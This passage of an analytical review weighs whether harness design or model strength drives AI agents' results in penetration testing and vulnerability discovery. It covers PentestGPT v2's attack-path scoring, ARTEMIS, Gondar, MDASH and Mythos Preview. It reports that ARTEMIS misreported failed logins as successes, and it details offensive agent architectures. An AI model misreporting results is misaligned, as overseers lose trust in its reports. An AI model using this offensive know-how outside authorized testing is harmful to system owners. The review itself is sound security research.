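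The evidence that better harnesses would close the gap is weaker when the agent has to reason about source code. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) gave agents real C and C++ programs and asked for an input that would make the program take a particular branch. Producing such an input is part of proving a memory error, although the chosen branch need not contain a flaw. When seven models in Claude Code could check how close an input came to the target, their average pass rate rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. Even with this feedback, they reached the right function 75% of the time but took the right branch in fewer than half of those cases. The main difficulty was working out what conditions the input had to satisfy, which depends more on the model's reasoning than on its ability to navigate the code.

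### How PentestGPT v2 decides what to try

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 to address both types of failure. For Type A, it provides 38 security tools with fixed input and output formats, along with searchable documentation. Deng and colleagues think Type B failures ultimately occur because agents can't tell a promising path from a hopeless one while working, so the system also estimates how difficult each line of attack is.

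The estimate combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- **Remaining steps (H):** the model estimates how many steps are left on each open branch, and the harness rescales the estimates so that the longest branch gets 1 and the shortest gets 0. In a pilot study, the estimates were off by about four steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well.
- **Strength of evidence (E):** a working password counts as 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a known exploit as 0.8, a software version that matches a known flaw as 0.5, and speculation as 0.3. The harness averages these scores along the path.
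- **Context load (C):** this is the share of the model's context window already in use. In a separate test, models followed instructions correctly 94% of the time when the window was up to 40% full, but only 61% when it was 80% full.
- **Past success (S):** this is the success rate so far on the branch, smoothed so that a few early results don't dominate.

The difficulty score is

$$D = 0.3H + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S)$$

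Suppose an agent attacking the clinic's server has used 30% of its context window and has two open branches. The first is to guess an administrator's password. It has the longer estimated path (H = 1), only speculative evidence (E = 0.3) and a run of failures (S = 0.1), so D = 0.75. The second is to exploit a confirmed database flaw. It has the shorter estimated path (H = 0), good evidence (E = 0.8) and a neutral record (S = 0.5), so D = 0.22.

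If D is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information before it attacks, and if D is below 0.3, it attacks at once. Between those values, the model decides which to do. The agent would therefore exploit the database flaw but investigate further before guessing more passwords. If a branch still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the harness drops it.

PentestGPT v2 also has to choose which branch to work on next. It keeps a tree of facts, guesses and actions outside the model's context, and gives each branch a promise score P, which begins as the model's estimate of the chance of success. After each action, the new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of a result score, which is 1.0 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. One failure would lower P from 0.6 to 0.45. The harness then picks the branch with the highest value of

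$$P + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} - 0.5D$$

Here N is the total number of actions so far and n is the number spent on that branch. The middle term is larger for branches the agent has neglected, so the agent eventually explores them. If the agent takes over a machine, that machine becomes the starting point for new branches, and any passwords found there can allow the harness to reopen branches it had dropped. A separate memory stores these discoveries and gives the model only those relevant to the current branch.

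As a result, PentestGPT v2 explored an average of 7.8 branches per machine on the 13 practice machines, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and it left an unproductive path after about 5 steps instead of 12. On one machine, the original agent made 47 failed attempts to crack a password without changing its approach. PentestGPT v2 met the same obstacle, looked for another way in and took over the machine.

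### What the new harness achieved

With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 completed 91% of the XBOW tasks in the best of three trials and 89% on average. The best of the four older harnesses tested with the same model reached 60%. Deng and colleagues then started from a plain harness and added the new components one at a time, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

| Harness | XBOW tasks | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
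|---|---|---|---|
| Command line and simple prompt | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty estimate and tree search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

This is the study's best evidence that harness changes help a fixed model, and the pattern of gains fits the diagnosis. Tools produced the largest gain on the short XBOW tasks and none on GOAD, where planning and memory mattered more. But the GOAD result is only two additional hosts. Deng and colleagues also designed the winning system themselves and ran the older ones with default settings.

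Deng and colleagues also report that adding the difficulty estimate reduced the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27%, while the Type A rate stayed at 42%. The 27% and 42% can't both be shares of the remaining failures, because they don't add up to 100%. They are probably shares of the original failures, so that of every 100, 58 were Type B and only 27 of those remained. The paper gives this result in its introduction without the underlying counts, so the step-by-step comparison in the table is more reliable.

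If the figure is roughly right, Type B failures are not evidence of a hard ceiling, because a new harness with better planning halved them. Deng and colleagues say these failures persist "regardless of tooling", but by tooling they mean tools and knowledge, not the whole harness.

Some failures remained. PentestGPT v2 never took over one practice machine, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation. It identified the service, failed three times to find a way in, and dropped the branch because its difficulty score had risen. Deng and colleagues call such cases "irreducible", arguing that they require creative reasoning that better tools or prompts can't supply. This example doesn't establish that, because the harness ended the search after three attempts. With more attempts, the model might have succeeded or might still have failed.

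The practice machines also have public walkthroughs that the models may have seen in training. To avoid this problem, Deng and colleagues entered the agent in a live competition with 13 new machines, whose solutions were not published until the season ended. It took over 10 of them, including all eight rated easy or medium, but neither of the two rated hardest. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to explain its success, but the older harnesses did not compete, so the result doesn't show how much the new design contributed.

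### Do harnesses matter less as models improve?

Deng and colleagues found evidence against the harness argument too. With GPT-4o, the five older harnesses completed between 27% and 39% of the XBOW tasks. With GPT-5, they completed between 40% and 49%. Three of the five gained at least 12 points from the new model, which is as much as the difference between the best and worst harnesses with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues think many of the older features, such as summaries of earlier work, made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

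The convergence is weaker in percentage points than in relative terms. The best harness's lead over the worst fell from 44% with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5, but only from 12 to 9 percentage points. When Deng and colleagues ran four older harnesses with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, the best beat the worst by 11 points, and PentestGPT v2 beat the best of these by 24. The older designs had come to perform similarly to one another and to a plain command line, but a different design could still do much better.

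Coding agents show a similar trend. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The later range covers fewer harnesses, which would narrow it even if harnesses mattered as much as before.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found an even smaller effect when it tested three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness can still matter despite its small share, because most of the variance in a pass-or-fail test comes from factors other than the model or harness. If about half of all runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance means that the average success rate for a typical harness is about three percentage points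 from the overall mean. The same calculation gives about eight points for the models.

In *SWE-Test*, by contrast, the harness made a large difference. With feedback, Qwen3.7-Max passed 30% of the tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in Qwen's own coding harness, 1.7% in OpenAI's Codex and none in a simple harness called Terminus 2. The scores near zero may reflect a poor fit between model and harness rather than subtle differences in planning. The measured effect of a harness therefore depends heavily on which harnesses a study includes, because three competent designs may produce nearly the same results, while a bad one can make a model score far below its ability.

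Stronger models may also need less help. Feedback raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 8.3% to 35%, but the strongest model in *SWE-Test*, Qwen3.8-Max, rose only from 50% to 55%. Galea Curmi and Wilde saw the same tendency on the Conduit codebase.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

The premise that harness gains carry over to real software is harder to test, because someone has to run the same model in several harnesses on a real target. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) did this on a university network of about 8,000 machines. It compared ten human professionals, six existing agents and ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor assigns work to any number of sub-agents and writes instructions for each, while a checking module tries to reproduce findings before they are submitted.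 ARTEMIS can work for many hours by summarizing its progress, clearing the context and resuming.

Each finding earned points for technical complexity and severity. Three harnesses used GPT-5 and submitted findings:

| Agent | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
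| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |

The last version of ARTEMIS produced the study's headline result, placing second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It used several models, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its lead over Codex and CyAgent cannot be attributed to the harness alone. The fair comparison is between the three agents that used GPT-5. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS beat five of the professionals, Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none.

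Part of this advantage came from working longer. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. Keeping an agent working is a real benefit of a harness, but the comparison does not show how Codex and CyAgent would have done if they had kept going. Three other existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled in the early stages. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, which shows that prompts and task division can determine whether a model attempts the work.

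Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with both harnesses on the 40 Cybench challenges. ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference of about one task, which they attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS's score was more than twice CyAgent's. The better harness therefore helped more on the live network than on the benchmark, which supports the harness argument. This is plausible because a short challenge gives an agent little use for planning or delegation. But the network result rests on one run per agent and a difference of two valid findings, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for adequate statistical tests.

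ARTEMIS's mistakes on the network had several causes. It had no tool for operating graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through such an interface. It also reported successful logins when the server had sent it back to the login page, an error that a better checking stage could catch.

Other failures are harder to attribute to either the model or the harness. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the agent hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once, so they conclude that it struggled to recognize vulnerabilities rather than to exploit them. The model may be responsible for that, but the agent also tended to submit a minor finding on a machine and move on, which a different harness could discourage.

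The ARTEMIS test is only partly comparable to vulnerability discovery in source code. The agents mainly probed running machines from the outside, and the flaws on the network included default passwords, outdated services and a mail server that let anyone send messages. Finding these flaws requires choosing among thousands of targets, much like deciding where to look in a large codebase, but it doesn't require working out from the code that a function lacks a check, as finding the clinic's invoice flaw does. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

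### Combining agents with a fuzzer

Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, worked directly with source code. Its system Gondar combines language-model agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a test on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities were real published flaws, 20 came from the competition, and the team planted the other 15.

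Jazzer alone exploited eight of the flaws in 12 hours on three processor cores, and the same number in 24 hours on 50 cores. Random changes to inputs seldom produced the well-formed files that many of the flaws required, and more computing power didn't solve that problem.

Gondar first lists potentially dangerous operations, such as running a system command, and an agent removes those that an attacker cannot exploit. A second agent writes inputs meant to reach the remaining operations, and a third turns the inputs that succeed into working exploits. Meanwhile, Jazzer mutates the agents' inputs and sends back any that reach a dangerous operation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar exploited 41 of the 54 flaws.

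Together, the agents and the fuzzer, Jazzer, found seven flaws that neither found alone. For one of these, an agent produced an almost correct archive file, and Jazzer altered it until it triggered the flaw. This is good evidence that a harness can extend what a model achieves by combining it with a tool that has different strengths. Removing the exploitation agent also reduced the number of exploited flaws from 37 to 18. The model mattered too, since the same harness exploited 27 flaws with the small GPT-5-nano and 35 with the open model GLM-5.

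The seven flaws were part of the controlled test, so they don't show that the gains carry over to the field. Gondar found three zero-days in real software during the competition and has found another since. These four discoveries show that Gondar works there, but not how much its design contributed, because Team Atlanta does not report how a simpler harness performed on the same code.

The method is much closer to source-code discovery than ARTEMIS is, because the agents read the program and trace how input reaches a dangerous operation. But the projects came with entry points for the fuzzer, and success depended on Jazzer's automatic checks, which would miss a business-logic flaw like the clinic's.

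### Claims from Google and Microsoft

Naptime developed into Big Sleep. In October 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow tests with Meta's original prompt. Anyone who judged the model by that score would have badly underestimated what it could do in a better harness.

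Google's researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems, because this was easier for the model than an open-ended search. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change that started the successful run. The researchers failed to rediscover the flaw with 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing, but still thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent overall.

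Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". It describes MDASH, a system that runs more than 100 specialized agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each suspected flaw, as in the checking stages of Mandiant's AVDH, and others try to trigger it. Microsoft's engineers reached their conclusion about the harness after using MDASH to find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical.

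Microsoft supports this argument with MDASH's score on CyberGym. The system used generally available models and scored about five points higher than the next entry. It also found 27 of 28 past vulnerabilities in one Windows component when Microsoft ran it on older versions of the code. This second result may overstate the harness's ability, because knowledge of the answers may have shaped the system. Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes, and wrote a special module for testing flaws in this component.

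The 16 Windows flaws are real discoveries in important software. For two of them, Microsoft gives reasons why a system built on a single model would tend to miss the flaw, such as the need to compare code across six files. But it doesn't report running such a system on the same code. To show that the harness was responsible for the discoveries, Microsoft would need to run the same models in a plain harness with an equal budget and compare the results.

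## Separating the harness from the model

Microsoft's account of MDASH lacks a comparison run, but a single one would not settle the matter, because the gain from a harness can depend on the model inside it. Researchers can separate the two with a crossed design, in which they run several models in each of several harnesses on the same flaws. Here is an invented result for two models and two harnesses on 100 flaws:

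| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 found | 50 found |
| Newer model | 60 found | 65 found |

A team that moves from the older model in the plain harness to the newer model in the rich one finds 45 more flaws. If it changes the harness first, the harness accounts for 30 of those and the model for 15. If it changes the model first, the model accounts for 40 and the harness for 5. Both accounts are correct. They differ because the rich harness helps the older model far more than the newer one, which statisticians call an interaction:

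$$(65-60)-(50-20)=-25$$

Researchers need results from all four cells to calculate the interaction between model and harness. They also need similar budgets across cells, and several runs per cell because an agent's results vary from run to run. Ideally, the flaws are not yet public, because a model that remembers a published flaw can report it in almost any harness. This contamination would make harnesses look less important than they are.

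### The Conduit study

Galea Curmi and Wilde came close to this design when they scanned Conduit, whose flaws were not yet public. Conduit is a TypeScript program that passes requests from applications to language models from several providers. Its source code is public, so the models used in the scan may have seen it in training.

Every model went through the same three stages of the DeepSec scanner:

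- **Scan:** pattern matching selects the files most likely to contain a flaw, about 150 from a larger repository.
- **Process:** an agent investigates these files in batches and reports suspected flaws, each with a severity rating.
- **Revalidate:** the same model rechecks its reports in a new session, and only those it still considers real go forward.

Galea Curmi and Wilde then grouped the surviving reports by root cause, so that several descriptions of one mistake counted once. A model from a different family reviewed each new flaw in the source code, and a PoC had to reproduce it on an isolated copy. This is level three on their evidence scale, which runs from zero (an unchecked report) to five (a flaw confirmed by the maintainers or a CVE record). The 265 vulnerabilities are therefore reproducible, but Conduit's maintainers might accept some as tolerable risks or already block them with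 protections outside the code.

One part of the study compares 24 pairings of model and runner, all with DeepSec's standard prompt. A runner, such as OpenAI's Codex or the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, is the inner harness that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The other part takes four of these pairings and changes what the agent receives in the process stage.

### What the prompt and the call graph added

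The minimal prompt is a few sentences asking the model to find security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt tells the model to think like an attacker, defines the severity levels, lists about 27 categories of flaw and explains how to rule out false alarms. One category covers database lookups that use an ID supplied by the user without checking ownership, which is the clinic's invoice flaw.

Another version adds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, with notes on where outside input enters and which operations are dangerous. The first three columns of numbers below show the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs. The last column compares the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt plus call graph, and weights each vulnerability by severity, from 5 points for critical to 2 for low.

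| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph | Change in weighted yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | +2% |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's main result is that the benefit shrinks as the model gets stronger. They suggest that weaker models stop early and miss connections between functions, which the graph supplies, while GPT-5.5 can find those connections without it. The decline looks steady partly because the gains are given as percentages. In severity points, the first three models gained between 42 and 51, while GPT-5.5 gained 6. Gemma-4-31B's percentage gain is so high mainly because its score without the graph was so low.

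The result also combines the effects of two changes, an engineered prompt and a call graph. The prompt alone helped all four models in both runs and more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities GLM-5.1 found. Adding the call graph then helped only Gemma-4-31B. GLM-5.1 fell from 71.5 vulnerabilities to 42.0, so its 36% improvement is the net of a large gain from the prompt and a smaller, but still large, loss from the graph.

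Some of GLM-5.1's gain from the engineered prompt may come from extra computation. Its runs cost about $71 each with that prompt, compared with $13 with the minimal prompt and $24 with the graph. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not fix the budget, and they took the engineered-prompt results from the comparison of 24 pairings instead of running that version alongside the others.

Two runs per cell are also too few for precise estimates. With the graph version instead of the minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found 29 vulnerabilities rather than 36 in the first run, but 55 rather than 25 in the second. GPT-5.5 found ten fewer in one run and ten more in the other, so its average did not change. When a different tool, Trailmark, built the graph, GPT-5.5 averaged 91.0 vulnerabilities, 11 more than with the minimal prompt. The 2% figure therefore applies to one particular addition to the harness, and other additions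 might help GPT-5.5 more.

The models also used different runners, which further weakens the comparison between them. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Composer-2.5 in Cursor, both full commercial coding tools, while GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B ran in mini-SWE-agent. The two models with the largest percentage gains thus had the simplest runner. The extra context may have made up for a weak model, a simple runner or both, and separating these explanations would require testing the same models with their runners swapped.

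Even with the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 had a harness. Pattern matching had already chosen the files, the agent could explore the code, and the revalidation stage filtered its reports. The 2% therefore shows that one richer set of instructions and context added little to a harness that already worked. GPT-5.5 could still do much worse without a harness.

### Twenty-four pairings on the same code

The comparison of 24 pairings tests the model's effect more directly, because 15 of the models used mini-SWE-agent with the same prompt and candidate files. Their average yields still differed more than tenfold, from 11.5 vulnerabilities for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to 121.0 for GLM-5.3.

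In a rough comparison within the GLM family, improving the prompt raised the yield nearly as much as upgrading the model. Replacing the minimal prompt with the engineered one raised GLM-5.1's yield by 41, and replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.3 in the same runner raised the yield by 49.5.

Newer versions did not always find more vulnerabilities. The 0813 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro found 50.0 per run, compared with 69.0 for the 0423 version, but its rate of rejected or unconfirmed reports was 5.5%, down from 26.3%. A team with little time to check reports might prefer the 0813 version.

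Price was a poor guide to yield. These are some of the higher-yielding pairings, with several well-known models for comparison:

| Model | Runner | Vulnerabilities per run | Rejected or unconfirmed | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | mini-SWE-agent | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
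| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenCode | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 80.0 | 8.6% | $1.52 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |

GPT-5.6 Luna found more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5 in the same runner, at less than a tenth of the cost per vulnerability. The costs are approximate because some are actual charges and others are estimates from list prices. They also exclude the shared work of merging, reviewing and reproducing the findings, and models with many false reports create more of this work.

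GLM-5.3 had the best coverage of any single model, but it found only 160 of the 265 vulnerabilities (60.4%) over its two runs. The other 105 were all in files that GLM-5.3 also received, and other models found them with the same prompt. Neither the choice of files nor the wording of the prompt can have made them impossible to find, so the remaining explanations are the model, the runner and chance. A team that wants better coverage could run several cheap models before it redesigns its harness.

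### Changing the runner

Galea Curmi and Wilde kept each model in one runner throughout. The *SWE-Test* benchmark, by Shi and colleagues, fills that hole in the design, although its agents have to reach a chosen branch of a program and not necessarily a flaw. Five of its models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, which gives a complete grid. These are the shares of tasks they passed when they could check how close an input came to the target:

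| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |

Every model did better in Claude Code, by an average of 26 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst model in either column. The gain ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 32 for GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five in Claude Code, so these results don't suggest that better models benefit less from the harness. Without feedback, Claude Code's average lead was only about 9 points.

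More activity does not explain why Kimi-K2.6 passed more tasks in some harnesses than in others. In Terminus 2, it made a median of 242.5 tool calls per task, checked its progress 25.5 times, and passed 3.7% of the tasks. In Kimi Code, made by the model's own developer, it passed 16.7% with 68 calls and four checks. It did better still in Claude Code, a competitor's product, so a harness from the model's own developer is not necessarily the best match.

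The grid has weaknesses. Each model tried each task once, and Shi and colleagues excluded runs without a valid score, so some Terminus 2 results cover fewer than 60 tasks. Reasoning effort also affected the scores. With feedback, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code passed 25.0% of the tasks at low effort and 38.3% at high effort. The harness can set reasoning effort, but the model does the extra reasoning, so the effect can't be cleanly attributed to either.

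The Conduit and *SWE-Test* results seem to conflict only because the two studies changed different parts of the harness. Better prompts and context barely helped GPT-5.5, while a different runner greatly changed the scores of several capable models. A model that can already explore code, run commands and keep track of its work may gain little from a longer prompt, but it may fail if its runner handles these tasks badly.

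Models still perform very differently with a good runner. In another part of *SWE-Test*, five models searched 11 programs for up to 12 hours each, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven confirmed bugs, GLM-5.2 found five and Qwen3.7-Max found none.

### The simple harness used with Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview produced large numbers of findings with a simple harness, which suggests that an elaborate one is not essential. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe this harness, which Anthropic had already used with earlier models, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the target program and its source code in a container without internet access, start Claude Code and give the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms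 hypotheses and runs the program to test them. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a PoC.

To make the search efficient, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and agents start with the highest-rated files. Each agent concentrates on a different file, which reduces duplicate findings. At the end, another Mythos Preview agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

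With this harness, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. Searching with a simple harness can therefore still be expensive, and it would be unfair to compare this harness with a rival given a budget of only $50.

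Anthropic's internal tests suggest that the model was responsible for much of the improvement. In one test, its models try to crash about 1,000 open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points, with one run per entry point. Anthropic grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first two tiers in about 250 to 275 cases and the third tier once. Mythos Preview reached the first two tiers 595 times and the top tier on ten fully patched targets.

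The difference was greater in a test of exploitation. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test began with flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so it provides little evidence about discovery.

These results are the best evidence in this area that a new model can bring a large improvement without a new harness. However, they come from the model's developer, and Carlini and colleagues do not report whether Mythos Preview used more computation per run than its predecessors. The harness was simple, but it could run the target program and reliably confirm memory errors with AddressSanitizer. Most of the showcased flaws are memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify, so the same harness might do less well on flaws such as missing permission checks.

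### Small models and the missing search

The security company AISLE drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same flaws. Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". The argument is based on the test in which eight models, some of them small and cheap, all recognized the FreeBSD flaw. Each model received the faulty function and some background in a single request, with no tools. Fort reasons that a good harness would find such functions anyway, so a cheap model could do the rest.

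An obvious objection is that showing the models the relevant code removed the need to search for it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's task to telling a needle from a single straw. A former penetration tester adds in the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that the prompts contained hints. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw included an instruction to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer. Even with that hint, only one of the eight models explained the whole flaw.

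Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in an autonomous scan. In a later addition to the test, six of the models examined the repaired FreeBSD function three times each and wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A harness that showed such models every function in an operating system would produce a very large number of false alarms.

AISLE then tested whether a harness could supply the missing search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, so the model doesn't have to decide where to look. For each file, the model writes a short security briefing, uses it to look for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds.

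Three open models took both tests, which gives a small comparison of the same models in two settings:

| Nine runs in total, three per model | Function shown, single request | Whole file, nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the FreeBSD flaw | 9 | 6 |
| Correctly ignored the repaired code | 5 | 8 |

The harness removed most of the false alarms about this flaw but lowered recall somewhat. The task was also harder, since the file has 1,653 lines and the models were no longer told which function mattered.

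AISLE next ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the model's own review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, found several real bugs and reported them to the maintainers, who have confirmed at least one. All of AISLE's model use that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

This answers part of the objection well, because a cheap model found new bugs in a large codebase without being told where to look. But scanning every file shifts much of the difficulty from finding bugs to sorting reports. The FreeBSD flaw might have appeared among hundreds of reports without reaching the top 40, and Fort does not test this. He also says nano-analyzer would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system found, and he does not claim that it rediscovered the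 OpenBSD flaw.

Two other security companies tested public models on the same flaws in different harnesses. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a faulty file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models ran in Claude Code with tools, and none correctly identified the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a more structured test, in which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed the code in chunks. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

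Together, these results compare Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the same two harnesses on the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 failed in one harness and succeeded in the other, so the harness mattered. GPT-5.4 failed in both, so the better harness was not enough by itself. However, the companies may have used different rules for success. The flaw was also already public, and someone who knows the answer can reveal part of it through the prompt or the way they divide the code, even without naming the flaw.

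Semgrep also compared Mythos with other models on insecure direct object references, such as the clinic's invoice problem, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations on recall, and an older Claude model with the same precision found 69% more flaws. But Mythos ran in Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a language model to grade Mythos's reports but matched those from the other configurations against a fixed list. The model, the harness and the grading all differed, so the low rank could be due to any of them.

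## Do shared failures show a ceiling?

In most of the comparisons so far, changing the harness or the model changed the result. Sometimes, though, several harnesses and models stop at the same score and fail the same tasks. The main experimental argument for a hard ceiling is that these shared failures are caused by something other than the harness, perhaps by how language models reason.

Whether shared failures show a ceiling depends on how different the systems are and how many times each is run. Five harnesses that all lack a web browser will all fail a task that needs one, however capable the model is. Two models released a few months apart may share a weakness that the next generation lacks. If each system gets only a few runs, some tasks will go unsolved through bad luck.

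An older study shows how a missing component can look like a limit of the models. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested six penetration-testing agents. None completed any of the man-in-the-middle tasks, in which the attacker intercepts live traffic between two machines. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "fundamental limitations of current LLMs", which work from text descriptions of the network and can't react within a fraction of a second. They then gave three agents a component that monitors the network and responds to changes, and report that it resolved the problem.

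The reported figures may be unreliable because, for each of the three agents, the baseline score and the gains from five added components sum to exactly 100%, which is unlikely for measured success rates. Even so, the six shared failures were poor evidence about the models, because none of the agents could monitor the network at the time.

### Nineteen of thirty

Bouchari and colleagues make the clearest case for a ceiling. They chose 30 web challenges covering 14 types of flaw and solved them all by hand so that they could see where agents went wrong. Each agent received only the address of a running website and had to obtain a secret string. The team tested GPT-5 in all three of their harnesses, which ranged from a lone executor to a version with a planner and an evaluator. For comparison, they tested GPT-4.1 in the simplest harness and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

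| Model | Harness | Tasks solved at least once (of 30) | Successful runs | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Executor | 9 | not reported | $1.43 |
| GPT-5 | Executor | 19 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5 | Executor and evaluator | 19 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5 | Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 19 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 |

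Bouchari and colleagues blame the models' reasoning, not the design of the agents, because the last four agents tied. In their view, a better harness makes an agent cheaper to run and more consistent, but doesn't extend what it can solve.

The result for the older GPT-4.1, in the first row of the table, weakens this conclusion. The same study a year earlier might have reported a ceiling at nine. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both date from the second half of 2025, so their agreement may reflect the limits of that generation of models more than the limits of language models in general.

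The four scores of 19 also come from different numbers of runs. Each GPT-5 harness had three runs per task and got credit if any succeeded, while Claude Code had one. The GPT-5 harnesses solved an average of 15.0, 16.7 and 17.7 tasks per run, and Claude Code solved 19 in its single run. With two more runs, Claude Code might have solved more than 19, and the four scores would no longer match.

A few failed runs don't show that a task is out of reach. GPT-5 had nine runs at each task across the three harnesses. An agent that solves a task in one run out of ten would fail all nine about 39% of the time. Runs also ended after 50 steps at most. The simplest harness often hit this limit when it failed, and the one with a planner tended to give up after about 40 steps.

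### What the failed tasks required

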